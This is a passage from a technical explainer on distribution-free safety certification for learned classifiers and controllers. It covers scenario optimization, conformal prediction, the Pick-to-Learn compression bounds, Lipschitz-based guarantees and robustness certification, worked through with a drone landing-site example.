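Each dropped sample counts in the binomial tail like one more variable. The factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which samples to drop. For the circle around 500 sites, dropping six gives a factor of 28 and raises the bound at 99.9% confidence from 2.2% to 5.1%. The company has to decide whether a smaller circle is worth that increase.

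*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) describes a stricter procedure that removes the factor. The engineer solves the problem, drops all d support samples, solves it again and continues until r samples are gone. In its simplest form, the result applies to problems that always have exactly d support samples. The straight band around the patients meets this condition, but the circle doesn't, because sometimes only two sites determine it. For a band around 500 points, dropping six in two rounds of three gives a risk bound of 4.2%.

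Accepting a few violations can enlarge a safe region considerably. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) used a neural network to estimate the starting states from which three simulated cars could avoid colliding. When they required a region with no failures in the sample, its volume was 0.56 on their scale, and they could certify 99.999% of it as safe. When they allowed some failures, the volume rose to 0.81 and the certified share fell to 99.974%. They regard this as a small decrease in safety, but the permitted share of unsafe states rose 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%. This share is measured within the region, so it corresponds to the selective risk.

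O'Sullivan and colleagues object that the discarding theorem requires r to be fixed in advance, whereas Lin and Bansal count the failures after sampling. This affects the derivation more than the numbers, because the binomial bound for failed tests gives the same figures if the region is fixed before sampling. Comparing many candidate regions would require dividing δ among them, but Lin and Bansal use a δ of 10⁻¹⁶. Even with a million candidates, each tested at that level, the probability that any of the bounds fails would be at most one in ten billion.

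### Deriving scenario and conformal bounds from each other

Lin and Bansal also showed that split conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from ranked calibration scores, is a form of scenario optimization. O'Sullivan and colleagues derived bounds in both directions.

Scenario optimization leads to conformal prediction when the choice of a threshold is treated as a design problem with one variable. The engineer discards the r highest of n scores and chooses the lowest threshold that is at least as high as all the remaining scores, which is the (r + 1)-th highest score. With d = 1, the factor for discarding equals 1, so the bound is B(r; n, ε). Setting s = r + 1 gives B(s − 1; n, ε), the same condition that probabilistic scaling uses. The average violation probability is (r + 1)/(n + 1), which is the usual conformal guarantee.

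The other direction starts with a design problem that always has exactly d support samples. Each case's score measures how close the case comes to violating its constraint, or how far it exceeds the constraint, after the design has taken that case into account. At a target error of d/(n + 1), the conformal prediction set contains exactly the cases whose constraints the original design satisfies. The conformal guarantee therefore implies that the average violation probability is at most d/(n + 1). This bounds only the average and does not give the bound for the sample in hand.

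Because of this connection, variables and dropped samples count toward the same total. With 3,000 sites, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, that total can be at most 21. The company can set a threshold, which is one variable, and drop 20 samples. For a design that always has three support samples, it can drop 18 in six rounds.

### Properties chosen after the design

A company may want to know whether a finished design has a property that it did not use in making the design. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) show how to use only the original sample to bound the probability that the property fails to hold in a new case.

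The method counts the design's support samples and any other samples that lack the new property. A bound for designs whose complexity is known only after training then converts the total into a risk level. This works because the design and the number of samples that lack the property can be treated as a single result. A new case acts like a support sample if it changes that result, either by violating the original constraint, which changes the design, or by lacking only the new property, which raises the count but leaves the design unchanged.

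The company can therefore add safety labels to the circle it drew without them. Suppose surveyors visit the 500 sites afterwards and find that ten of those inside are unsafe. These ten and the support samples, of which there are at most three, total at most 13. At 99.9% confidence, the probability that a new site is outside the circle or unsafe is at most 6.6%. If the drones landed anywhere inside the circle, their joint risk would also be at most 6.6%.

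If the company instead surveyed 500 fresh sites and found ten unsafe ones inside the circle, the binomial bound on the joint risk would be 4.8%. Both approaches require 500 visits, so fresh sites are better if the company can draw them. Reusing the first sample is useful when its sites are already labelled or new ones are hard to obtain. If the company checks several properties, it has to divide δ among them, as with candidate thresholds.

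## Bounds that depend on how many samples determined the classifier

Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the convex bound doesn't apply, and networks usually have too many weights for it to be useful anyway. One network in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* (Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, 2023) has nearly 1.2 million weights and is trained on at most 1,000 images. Counting support samples directly doesn't help either, because in ordinary training every example shifts the weights a little. Removing any example therefore changes the network, so all n samples count as support samples.

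The remedy is to train the network so that only a few samples determine it, and to count those samples after training. The bound then depends on this count, k, rather than on the number of weights.

### Sample compression and preference

Littlestone and Warmuth introduced sample compression in 1986. A learning method compresses its sample if a subset of the training data is enough to reconstruct the classifier. *Sample Compression Unleashed* gives several examples. For a support vector machine, the subset consists of the training points that fix the boundary. For the perceptron, an early classifier that adjusts its boundary after each mistake, the subset consists of the training points that caused an adjustment.

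Suppose ten of the company's 3,000 sites determine its classifier, which then handles the other 2,990 correctly. Those 2,990 sites would be a clean test if the company had chosen the ten beforehand. Because it didn't, a general bound, which *Sample Compression Unleashed* takes from Laviolette and colleagues (2005), divides δ among all possible subsets. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose ten sites from 3,000, and the bound on the probability of mishandling a new site is 2.4% at 95% confidence.

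A much tighter bound holds if the selection has a property that Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, call preference. Preference means that if the method selects a subset T of the samples, it still selects T when any number of the other samples are removed.

For example, a rule might select the unsafe site with the highest score. From unsafe sites with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, it selects the one with 0.7. It still selects that site if we remove either or both of the others, so the rule has the preference property.

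*Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a rule that is not preferent. The rule takes points scattered uniformly at random on a circle, finds the largest gap between neighbours, and accepts every position outside that gap. The gap's two endpoints determine the result, so k = 2. But removing other points can merge their gaps into a new largest gap, which changes the selection. With 3,000 points, the bound for preferent rules would be 0.29% at 95% confidence. The largest gap covers more than 0.29% of the circle in about 35% of samples, so the bound would fail about seven times as often as the 5% allowed.

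### The bound

For a preferent rule, Campi and Garatti bound the probability that one new sample would change the selection. With confidence 1 − δ, it is at most ε(k, n, δ), where k is the number of selected samples. If k = n, the bound is 100%. Otherwise ε is the solution of

C(n, k) · (1 − ε)^(n − k) = (δ/n) · Σ C(m, k) · (1 − ε)^(m − k), with m running from k to n − 1.

On the left, C(n, k) counts the groups of k samples that the rule could have selected. The power of 1 − ε is the probability that none of the other n − k samples would change a selection whose risk is exactly ε. The right side is δ times the average of the same expression over sample sizes from 0 to n − 1, where sizes below k contribute zero.

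Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a short proof that explains this average. Let p(k, m) be the probability that, in a sample of m, the rule selects exactly the first k samples and their risk is above ε(k, n, δ). Each further sample leaves such a selection unchanged with probability below 1 − ε. By preference, therefore,

p(k, n) ≤ (1 − ε)^(n − m) · p(k, m).

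Combining this with the equation for ε gives

C(n, k) · p(k, n) ≤ (δ/n) · Σ C(m, k) · p(k, m).

Summing the left side over k gives the probability that the bound is false. On the right, the terms for each m add up to the probability of a bad selection from m samples, which is at most 1. There are n values of m, so the total is at most δ.

This flexibility loosens the bound, which is easiest to see at k = 0. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the compression bound is 0.45%, while a clean test of a fixed classifier on 1,000 separate cases gives 0.30%. The test's guarantee has to hold for only one classifier. The compression bound has to hold for whichever k the training produces, so only part of δ can be assigned to k = 0. The bound there equals that of a clean test with δ = 0.011. Dividing δ equally among the 1,000 values of k below n would have given a much looser bound of 0.99%.

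An engineer can compute ε from ordinary binomial probabilities, because the equation is equivalent to

nε · P(exactly k failures) = δ · P(more than k failures),

where both probabilities refer to n tests that each fail with probability ε.

A classifier may still misclassify some unselected samples. Campi and Garatti show that adding these samples to the selection preserves preference, so they count towards k. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, call this total the complexity. If eight samples determine a classifier and it fails on three others, its complexity is 11. The table gives the bounds for 3,000 sites at 95% confidence.

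| k | k/n | Fixed classifier that fails k tests | Learned classifier with complexity k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 0.72% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 10% | 11% | 12% |

For a 1% limit, the complexity can be at most 15, while a fixed classifier could fail 20 of its tests.

### Pick-to-Learn

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, doesn't have the preference property. Pick-to-Learn, the algorithm of Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, supplies it by controlling which samples the training method receives. The training method itself can be anything. The algorithm begins with an initial classifier and an empty training subset T, and then repeats four steps:

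1. It applies the current classifier to every sample outside T.
2. It finds the sample that the classifier handles worst, for example the one whose correct label the network considers least likely.
3. If the classifier handles even this sample correctly, it stops.
4. Otherwise it adds the sample to T, retrains the classifier on T alone and returns to the first step.

The final size of T is k. The selection is preferent because each step picks the worst remaining sample, and removing a sample that was never the worst changes none of the picks. The training method has to give the same classifier whenever it receives the same list of samples, so the company should fix any random seed without looking at the data.

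If the final classifier gets a new input wrong, adding that input to T and running the algorithm again changes the selection, because the algorithm picks the input at some point. The classifier's risk is therefore at most the probability that a new input changes the selection, which ε bounds. The risk can be lower than this probability because a new input may be the worst at an early stage, and so change the selection, even though the final classifier would have classified it correctly. Paccagnan and colleagues identify this difference as the only source of looseness in their method, apart from the small gap in the bound itself.

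A good initial classifier reduces the number of early picks. The company could train it on some of its sites, but only the remaining sites would then count towards n.

The company also has to decide what counts as a failure. If it counts only unsafe sites that the classifier accepts, the guarantee applies directly to the joint risk, but an initial classifier that rejects every site passes immediately with k = 0. Counting rejected safe sites as failures too avoids this. The resulting bound covers all misclassifications, so it also bounds the joint risk, but less tightly.

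### Digits and curves

Paccagnan and colleagues tested the algorithm on telling 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They drew 60 separate sets of 1,000 images to represent fields where data are scarce. For each set they trained the same type of network in three ways and measured the error on 10,000 other images.

The two competitors were ordinary held-out testing with the binomial bound and PAC-Bayes, which bounds the average error of a randomly chosen classifier. PAC-Bayes starts with a probability distribution over classifiers and adds a penalty for how far training moves that distribution. The table shows averages at 96.5% confidence, with the best split of the data for each method.

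| Method | Certified error | Measured error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 min 1 s |
| Held-out test | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 min 1 s |

Pick-to-Learn produced the most accurate network, but held-out testing gave the tighter certificate. The comparison slightly favours the competitors, because Paccagnan and colleagues searched over both competitors' training settings without dividing δ among the settings. Their 2023 theorem also uses half of δ for a lower limit. Using all of δ for the upper limit, as in the equation above, would reduce the 14.3% bound by about 0.4 percentage points, which isn't enough to change the order.

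In its best version, Pick-to-Learn used 500 images to train the initial network and 500 for the bound. A bound of 14.3% corresponds to a k of about 47, so the final network depended on roughly 547 images, but it was as accurate as a network trained on all 1,000. The held-out method had to reserve 300 images for testing and could not train on them.

In a second experiment, a small network learned a curve from 200 noisy points, and a prediction failed if it missed by more than 0.1. Pick-to-Learn certified a failure rate of at most 17.2%, and the measured rate was 6.4%. Held-out testing certified at most 25.0%, and the measured rate was 17.3%. Because of the noise, even a perfect curve would fail about 4.6% of the time.

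Part of this advantage may come from how the algorithm picks samples rather than from the extra data. Gradient descent minimizes the average error, whereas Pick-to-Learn keeps adding points where the prediction is off by more than 0.1. Paccagnan and colleagues note that the held-out method did much worse even when it trained on almost all the data.

They also ran Pick-to-Learn around a support vector machine, which already compresses its sample, and got practically the same boundary as with the machine alone. In some runs T contained all the support vectors and a few extra examples from the first rounds, so early picks can raise k without affecting the result.

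Later work extends the method to classifiers that keep making errors and to losses other than right or wrong. *Sample Compression Unleashed* reports experiments with image networks, random forests and the language model DistilBERT. Its bounds don't depend on the number of weights, so a large model can get the same guarantee as a small one if it has the same error and uses the same number of samples.

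### Controllers

The bound can also cover results other than classifiers. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) applies the algorithm to problems where the designer wants a safe controller or a region that a system will stay in.

One problem was to draw a region that would contain the final state of a simulated oscillator. Pick-to-Learn used 2,000 simulated runs, 200 of them to set up the initial region. Its upper bound on the share of new runs that would end outside the region averaged 3.4%, with 99% confidence. For the same bound, conformal prediction and held-out testing both gave regions with a typical area of 0.41, compared with 0.36 for Pick-to-Learn, even when each used the best of nine ways to split the data.

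In another, they tuned a two-parameter controller on 128 simulated disturbances and bounded the probability that its cost would exceed a limit. Pick-to-Learn gave a bound of 29.4% and PAC-Bayes gave 35.3%, while the true probabilities were 16.4% and 17.9%. The comparison omits held-out testing, which might have given a lower bound. With only two parameters to tune, a controller tuned on just eight of the disturbances might perform about as well. If it did, and exceeded the limit on 20 of the other 120, the binomial bound at the same confidence would be 26%.

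In the third problem, a simulated drone had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering unsafe areas. The established method builds a set of models that contains the true system with high confidence, then designs a controller for the worst model in the set. From 50 recordings of wind, it certified a success rate of 38% on average, compared with more than 64% for Pick-to-Learn. Both used the same design technique, but Pick-to-Learn could apply it with less cautious models because its guarantee doesn't depend on whether the models are right.

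*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) adapts Pick-to-Learn to active learning, in which a program chooses the cases to label. Finding the worst sample normally requires labeling every sample, so the adapted version uses an approximate ranking and calibrates it with a form of conformal prediction.

### The cost of retraining

Pick-to-Learn trains a classifier once for every sample it selects. This took two minutes instead of five seconds for the digits. If a large network needs a day of training, 47 rounds could take more than six weeks.

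Each round can take less computation if it starts from the previous network and makes only a few adjustments, as Paccagnan and colleagues did with the digits. Adding several samples per round can also reduce computation. The theorem still holds, but T may be larger than necessary because some of the added samples would have become easy after training on the first one.

The 2025 version can stop before the classifier handles every sample, but the remaining failures then count towards k. For example, the company could stop after 30 rounds with four failures left and use the bound for k = 34. It could also record the classifier at 20 stopping points and choose the best one afterwards, if it divides δ among them. Dividing δ this way would raise the bound at k = 10 from 0.72% to about 0.9%.

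### Whether the bound can be improved

Paccagnan and Tirlea prove that preference alone doesn't allow a better bound. They construct a rule for which the bound is false with a probability as close to δ as they like.

With two samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 82.9% for k = 0 and 98.75% for k = 1. Suppose the samples are random numbers between 0 and 1. The rule keeps the smaller number if it doesn't exceed a threshold slightly above 0.829. If it keeps the smaller number, it also keeps the larger one when that doesn't exceed a second threshold, slightly above 0.9875. The rule keeps neither number (k = 0) with a probability of about 2.9%, and exactly one (k = 1) with a probability of about 2.1%. In both cases the bound fails, because the probability that a new number would change the selection is just above it. If the rule keeps both numbers, the bound is 100% and can't fail. The total probability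 of failure is therefore 5%, exactly what δ permits.

If the bound were lowered at any value of k without being raised at another, the failure rate of such a rule would exceed δ. Knowing more about the rule can still give a lower bound. The smallest circle around the company's sites never has more than three support samples, and the convex bound uses this fact to give 0.21%, compared with 0.36% from the general bound for k = 3.

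Garatti and Campi study how quickly the margin between the bound and k/n shrinks as the sample grows. They show that, at any confidence above 50%, no valid bound can be lower than k/n. For the failure rate of a fixed classifier, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For ε(k, n, δ), the largest margin over all k shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(ln n)/√n. Garatti and Campi prove that the extra factor of √(ln n) is avoidable, because a margin of order 1/√n is enough for every k at once. The risk of a learned classifier can therefore be estimated at the same rate as that of a fixed one.

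This doesn't contradict the tightness result, because the new bound is lower for some values of k and higher for others. With 3,000 samples and k = 1,500, the older function adds about 3.2 percentage points to 50%, which leaves room for improvement. But a single margin for every k must be at least about 1.5 points at this sample size, because it has to cover a fixed classifier that fails half its tests. For k = 0, the older function gives 0.15% in total, so it is far better for safety guarantees, which need a small k.

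### What one observed value of k implies

The confidence in all these bounds refers to the whole procedure, from drawing the sample to reporting the bound. A company that has observed k = 10 might want a stronger guarantee that the bound holds for at least 95% of samples with k = 10. Calafiore proves that no useful bound of this kind exists without further information.

His proof uses a rule that almost always accepts everything and returns a complexity of 0. It returns a complexity of k and accepts almost nothing only when all the samples fall in one tiny interval. This is so rare that it hardly affects the overall failure rate. But whenever the rule returns k, its risk is close to 100%, and any bound below that risk is false. Similarly, the bound in the two-sample example is true 95% of the time overall but false every time the rule keeps fewer than two numbers.

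This matters to a regulator who looks only at manufacturers with a low k. If 100 manufacturers each use a valid procedure, about five or fewer should report false bounds. Those five could all have a low k, so the error rate among the manufacturers the regulator looks at could be much higher than 5%.

Calafiore also shows what extra information is sufficient. His theorem covers rules in which a new sample fails exactly when it would join the samples that determine the result. Let V be the risk, and let q(n) be the probability that a sample of size n gives complexity k. Then for any number M of new samples,

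E[(1 − V)^M | k] = (q(n + M)/q(n)) · C(n, k)/C(n + M, k).

The left side is the probability that M new samples all pass, given the observed k. The equations for all M together determine the exact distribution of the risk. If q is the same at every sample size from n upwards, the result is the Beta distribution from calibration. Otherwise, the ratio q(n + M)/q(n) corrects that distribution.

The correction can be large. Suppose the company measures the slope and wind exposure of 20 sites and accepts any new site that exceeds neither maximum. If one site has both maxima, k is 1, and otherwise it is 2. Treating k as fixed in advance would give an average risk of 4.8% for k = 1 and 9.5% for k = 2. If slope and wind exposure are independent, the true average is 9.3% in both cases, because whether one site has both maxima is unrelated to how high they are. An engineer who observed k = 1 and treated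 it as fixed would therefore understate the average risk by about half.

To use the exact law, the company has to know q. Calafiore derives it for a few simple rules and suggests estimating it by simulation for others. By his formula, estimating q at ten sample sizes to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 simulated training runs per size, or 300,000 in all. That many runs is impractical for most neural networks. The method also requires a trustworthy simulator of the input distribution, so the result is no longer distribution-free. The theorem also doesn't cover Pick-to-Learn, because a new sample can join T even if the final classifier gets it right.

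For such methods, Calafiore falls back on an older inequality for compressed samples. With 3,000 sites, k = 10 and no remaining errors, it gives a bound of 27% at 95% confidence. The function ε(k, n, δ) is the better choice because it gives 0.72% under nearly the same assumptions.

### When to hold data back instead

The company can train on all 3,000 sites with Pick-to-Learn or reserve half of them for a test. At 95% confidence, the Pick-to-Learn bound is 0.72% if k = 10. A test on 1,500 reserved sites gives almost the same bound, 0.70%, if the classifier fails on five, and 0.20% if it fails on none. Pick-to-Learn gives a tighter bound than 0.20% only if k = 0.

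If the company wants to limit only the joint risk, a calibration set also lets it raise the threshold until the classifier rejects every unsafe site in the set, and the 0.20% bound still holds. Pick-to-Learn has no comparable control, because k depends on how hard the problem is.

Holding data back is therefore the better choice when data are plentiful. If 100,000 labelled sites are available, reserving 3,000 of them barely affects training, and the company avoids repeated retraining. Pick-to-Learn is better suited to problems where each case is expensive and the classifier is still improving with every extra example, as in the curve-fitting experiment. It also requires that a few well-chosen samples be enough to determine the classifier. If the classes overlap heavily, the algorithm keeps adding samples and k becomes a large share of n.

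If the classifier is already trained, a plain test on new sites takes less work and gives a tighter bound: 0.10% for 3,000 results without an error, compared with 0.15% from Pick-to-Learn. Pick-to-Learn is useful if the company wants the option of repairing the classifier with the same sites. The company would have to choose the algorithm before looking at the results and use the existing classifier as the starting point. If retraining once on the worst-handled site then fixes every remaining error, the complexity is 1 and the bound is 0.23%. After a plain test, the company would need a new sample to certify the repaired classifier.

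## Assumptions that extend safety from tested points to their surroundings

All the bounds so far apply to averages over many future sites. A customer may want to know whether one untested site is safe, but Vovk's theorem rules out a useful answer that holds for every distribution. The company therefore has to assume something that connects the untested site to the tested ones, and its choice determines what it can conclude and how the assumption can fail. It could assume that safety changes gradually between similar sites, that the classifier's answer is stable around each site, or that safe and unsafe sites follow known distributions.

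### A limit on how fast safety changes

Suppose the surveyors measure a safety margin at each site instead of recording only "safe" or "unsafe". The margin is positive at safe sites and negative at unsafe ones. Suppose also that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, which makes it Lipschitz continuous with constant L. At distance r from a tested site with positive margin h, the margin is then at least h − Lr. This is positive as long as r is below h/L, so a single test certifies that the ball of radius h/L around the site is safe.

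For clearance from obstacles, L = 1 by geometry, because moving the landing point by one metre changes its distance to the nearest obstacle by at most one metre. If a drone needs 2 metres of clearance and the surveyors measure 5, the margin is 3 metres, and every landing point within 3 metres of the measured one has enough clearance. If their instrument can be off by half a metre, the certified radius shrinks to 2.5 metres.

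Ground strength is a harder case because it can drop within a few centimetres at the edge of a frozen pond, so L would have to be very large and the certified balls would be tiny. The assumption also fails if the distance measure leaves out something that affects the margin, because two sites at distance zero can then have different margins and no finite L is large enough.

Samari and colleagues describe how to extend this argument to an entire region. The engineer tests enough points that every input in the region lies within r of one of them. If the smallest measured margin is at least Lr, the whole region is safe. For a deterministic system tested on a grid, this guarantee needs neither a risk level nor a confidence level. With random test points it still needs a confidence level, because some inputs might not lie within r of any test point. The engineer can check the margin condition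 only after testing, and it can fail even when the region is safe if a measured margin is too small for the spacing of the tests.

### The number of tests needed

Suppose each input variable ranges from 0 to 1, and a test certifies all inputs whose variables are each within r of the tested values. A grid that covers the whole space needs (1/(2r))^d tests for d variables:

| Variables | Tests for r = 0.1 | Tests for r = 0.05 |
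|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10 billion |

With 3,000 tests, the company could cover four variables at the larger radius, but not quite five.

The tests don't have to be evenly spaced. A site with twice the margin certifies a ball twice as wide, so clearly safe areas need fewer tests. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz study a related problem, which is to find the maximum of a Lipschitz function f and prove that the answer is correct to within an accuracy a. They show that the smallest possible number of evaluations is nearly proportional to

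∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + a)^d.

If f measures danger, most of the tests are needed where danger is close to its maximum. With ten variables, halving the term in brackets makes the integrand 1,024 times as large.

A company that can't cover the whole space could let its drones land only inside the certified balls. If L is right, every such landing has a sufficient margin. The drones would reject all other sites, and the company can bound the share of rejected sites in the same way as the missing mass.

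### Estimating L from data

When neither geometry nor physics supplies L, the steepest slope between any two test sites can serve as an estimate, but it is never higher than the true L and is usually lower. If the steepest observed slope is 2 but the true L is 4, a margin of 3 seems to certify a radius of 1.5, which is twice the correct radius of 0.75. Because all the balls share the same L, an underestimate makes all their radii too large.

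Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that L is the largest slope over the whole space, so data can't give an upper bound on it unless the analyst samples every input. Data can give a lower confidence bound, which Keslin proves approaches the true L as the sample grows. Data can therefore refute a proposed L but not confirm it. For example, if an engineer claims that L is 1 and two sites 3 metres apart have margins that differ by 4, the claim is false.

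Researchers in robotics often estimate L with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the procedure. The analyst draws a batch of pairs of data points, records the steepest slope, and repeats this for many batches. The analyst then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit, to these maxima and uses the fitted limit as the estimate of L.

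*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) adds a margin to its estimate of the Lipschitz constant L so that the estimate exceeds the true value with a probability the user chooses. The safety certificate then holds only with that probability. A higher probability requires a larger estimate, which makes the robot's plans more cautious. The probability depends on how accurately the Weibull curve describes slopes steeper than any in the data, which is an assumption about the distribution.

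Estimates of L based on sampled slopes can miss a steep change confined to a small area. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) criticises CLEVER, which estimates a neural network's L from its slope at random inputs, and concludes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." In the paper's example, a staircase function rounds each input to one of a fixed set of values before it reaches the network. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so the estimate implies that the network is highly stable, although its output still jumps from step to step. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz continuous, but random samples still seldom land on a ramp.

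Surveyors would face the same problem on a terraced hillside, where random slope measurements would seldom hit a retaining wall.

Estimating L also requires more samples as the number of variables grows. For n uniform random samples in d variables, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the worst-case probability of missing the true L by 3·exp(−nκt^(2d−1)), where t is the tolerance and κ depends on d. At a tolerance of 0.1, each additional variable multiplies the required sample by 100, before any change in κ. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) gives a faster least-squares algorithm that needs little prior knowledge of the function or the noise, but it also proves lower bounds on the number of samples any method needs.

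### Stability of the classifier's answer

The true safety margin is often unknown, but the company can examine its own classifier as closely as it likes. A classifier is locally robust at an input with radius ρ if it gives the same label to every input within distance ρ of that input. No useful classifier is locally robust everywhere, because a tiny change to an input next to the decision boundary can change its label.

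Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, therefore require robustness only where the classifier is sufficiently certain of its answer, and they allow a small probability of exceptions. Their method has four steps:

1. The analyst draws n inputs at random.
2. For each input, the analyst records the classifier's certainty and uses a separate program to find the distance to the nearest input with a different label.
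3. For a chosen certainty c and radius ρ, the analyst looks for counterexamples, which are sampled inputs with a certainty of at least c and a stable radius below ρ.
4. If there are none, the probability that a new input is a counterexample is below ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

This conclusion holds for all values of c and ρ at once, so the analyst can choose them after seeing the data. The proof plots each input as a point with two coordinates, certainty and stable radius. The counterexamples for any c and ρ fill one corner of this plane. A large enough sample is very likely to be an ε-net, meaning it contains a point from every such corner whose probability is at least ε. Any corner with no sampled points then has a probability below ε.

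The corners have a VC dimension of 2, however many variables the classifier uses. The required sample size is the smallest n that satisfies

n ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · [ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−nε/8))].

At 99% confidence, the formula gives 31,635 inputs for ε = 0.25% and 989,534 for ε = 0.01%. Half of δ covers the estimate of how often the classifier is certain. If its certainty is at least c for a share p of inputs, the risk of instability among those inputs is below ε/p, by the same arithmetic as for regions.

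Much of the requirement of 31,635 inputs comes from covering every c at once. If the analyst fixes c in advance, the smallest stable radius among the sufficiently certain inputs acts as a calibrated threshold of rank 1, so the formula for a clean record applies. With the same half of δ, 2,117 inputs are then enough for ε = 0.25%. Dividing that half among a list of 100 values of c raises the number to 3,957, about an eighth of 31,635.

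### Tests on image classifiers

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 neural networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. The largest network has about 9.5 million weights. In 211 of 230 runs, the results on 10,000 separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. In the worst case, an estimated 1.7% of sufficiently certain inputs were less stable than promised, above the 1% limit. Average running times ranged from 12 seconds for a small network to about five hours for the largest.

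Two programs measured the stable radius. One uses formal verification and reports a radius within which the label provably can't change. The other searches for a nearby input with a different label, so it may miss a closer one and report too large a radius. A guarantee based on the search therefore covers only the label changes that the search can find. The results were consistent in 78 of 80 runs with the formal program and in 133 of 150 with the search.

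The sampling also did not meet the theory's assumptions. Blohm and colleagues obtained nearly a million inputs by adding random noise to images held out from training. For the digits, there were 12,000 such images, so each appeared about 80 times. Noisy copies provide no information about styles of handwriting that are missing from the originals. Even with c fixed in advance, 12,000 independent images without a counterexample would support an ε no smaller than 0.044%, whereas the experiment used 0.01%.

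### Stable answers that are wrong

Certifying that a classifier's label stays the same near a tested site doesn't show that the label stays correct there. A classifier that accepts every site never changes its label, but it also accepts unsafe sites such as frozen ponds.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a label guaranteed not to change can become incorrect. They used a network for handwritten digits that, for 87% of test images, provably gives the labelled digit even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images within this limit until people saw a different digit. The network agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand, because it kept the original label, as its certificate guaranteed.

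A smaller radius reduces this problem but leaves the network sensitive to changes that don't matter. An ideal distance measure would place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because a program with that measure could classify any input by finding its nearest labelled example.

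For the drones, local robustness mainly helps with sensor errors. If the readings are off by less than ρ, the classifier makes the same decision as it would with exact readings. To conclude that neighbouring sites are actually safe, the company still needs the first assumption, a limit on how fast the true margin changes.

The program that issues certificates can also contain errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that attackers could exploit earlier certifiers that wrongly label some outputs as robust. Many of these certifiers use power iteration, which approximates how much a layer of the network can amplify a change. The approximation can be too low, which inflates the certified radius just as an underestimated L does. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming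 language that lets a computer check a proof that the code meets its specification.

### Known distributions of safe and unsafe cases

The third kind of assumption does give the risk at an individual site. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2025), in *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions*, suppose that the analyst knows how inputs are distributed among safe cases and among unsafe ones. Let f(x|S) and f(x|U) be these two densities, and let p be the share of safe cases. By Bayes' rule,

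P(safe | x) / P(unsafe | x) = p · f(x|S) / ((1 − p) · f(x|U)).

The risk at x is at most ε when this ratio is at least (1 − ε)/ε. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Γ(x) ≤ ln(ε/(1 − ε)) + ln(p/(1 − p)), where Γ(x) = ln f(x|U) − ln f(x|S).

The function Γ determines the shape of the safe region. Carlevaro and colleagues call the right-hand side its radius, although it can be negative. Changing ε or p moves the boundary from one contour of Γ to another. If both densities are normal with the same spread and correlations, the boundary is a straight line, or a hyperplane in more than two dimensions. With different spreads it can be an ellipse or a hyperbola.

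Suppose the drones measure only the roughness of the ground, which is normally distributed with a mean of 3 cm at safe sites and 7 cm at unsafe ones, and a standard deviation of 1 cm at both. Then Γ(x) = 4x − 20. If 90% of sites are safe and the company allows a 1% risk at each site, the radius is −4.60 + 2.20 = −2.40, so the drones may land where the roughness is at most 4.40 cm. For a 0.1% risk, the limit is 3.82 cm. If only half the sites are safe, the limit for a 1% risk is 3.85 cm.

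Because the analyst has chosen the two densities, the result is no longer distribution-free and the impossibility theorems don't apply to it.

Carlevaro and colleagues state their result for exponential families, a class that includes the normal and gamma distributions. Their definition is much broader than the usual one, since it allows any density proportional to exp(−g(x)), with almost no restriction on g. Any density that is positive everywhere has this form, including Student's t, which they list as an exception. The restrictive assumption is therefore that the analyst knows both densities.

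The company can compare the assumed densities with its data, but it has the least data in the region that matters most to the formula. If 300 of its 3,000 sites are unsafe, only one or two of those 300 should have a roughness below 4.40 cm. A standard test of whether the roughness of unsafe sites is normally distributed depends mostly on the bulk of them, around 7 cm, and gives little information about the tail below 4.40 cm.

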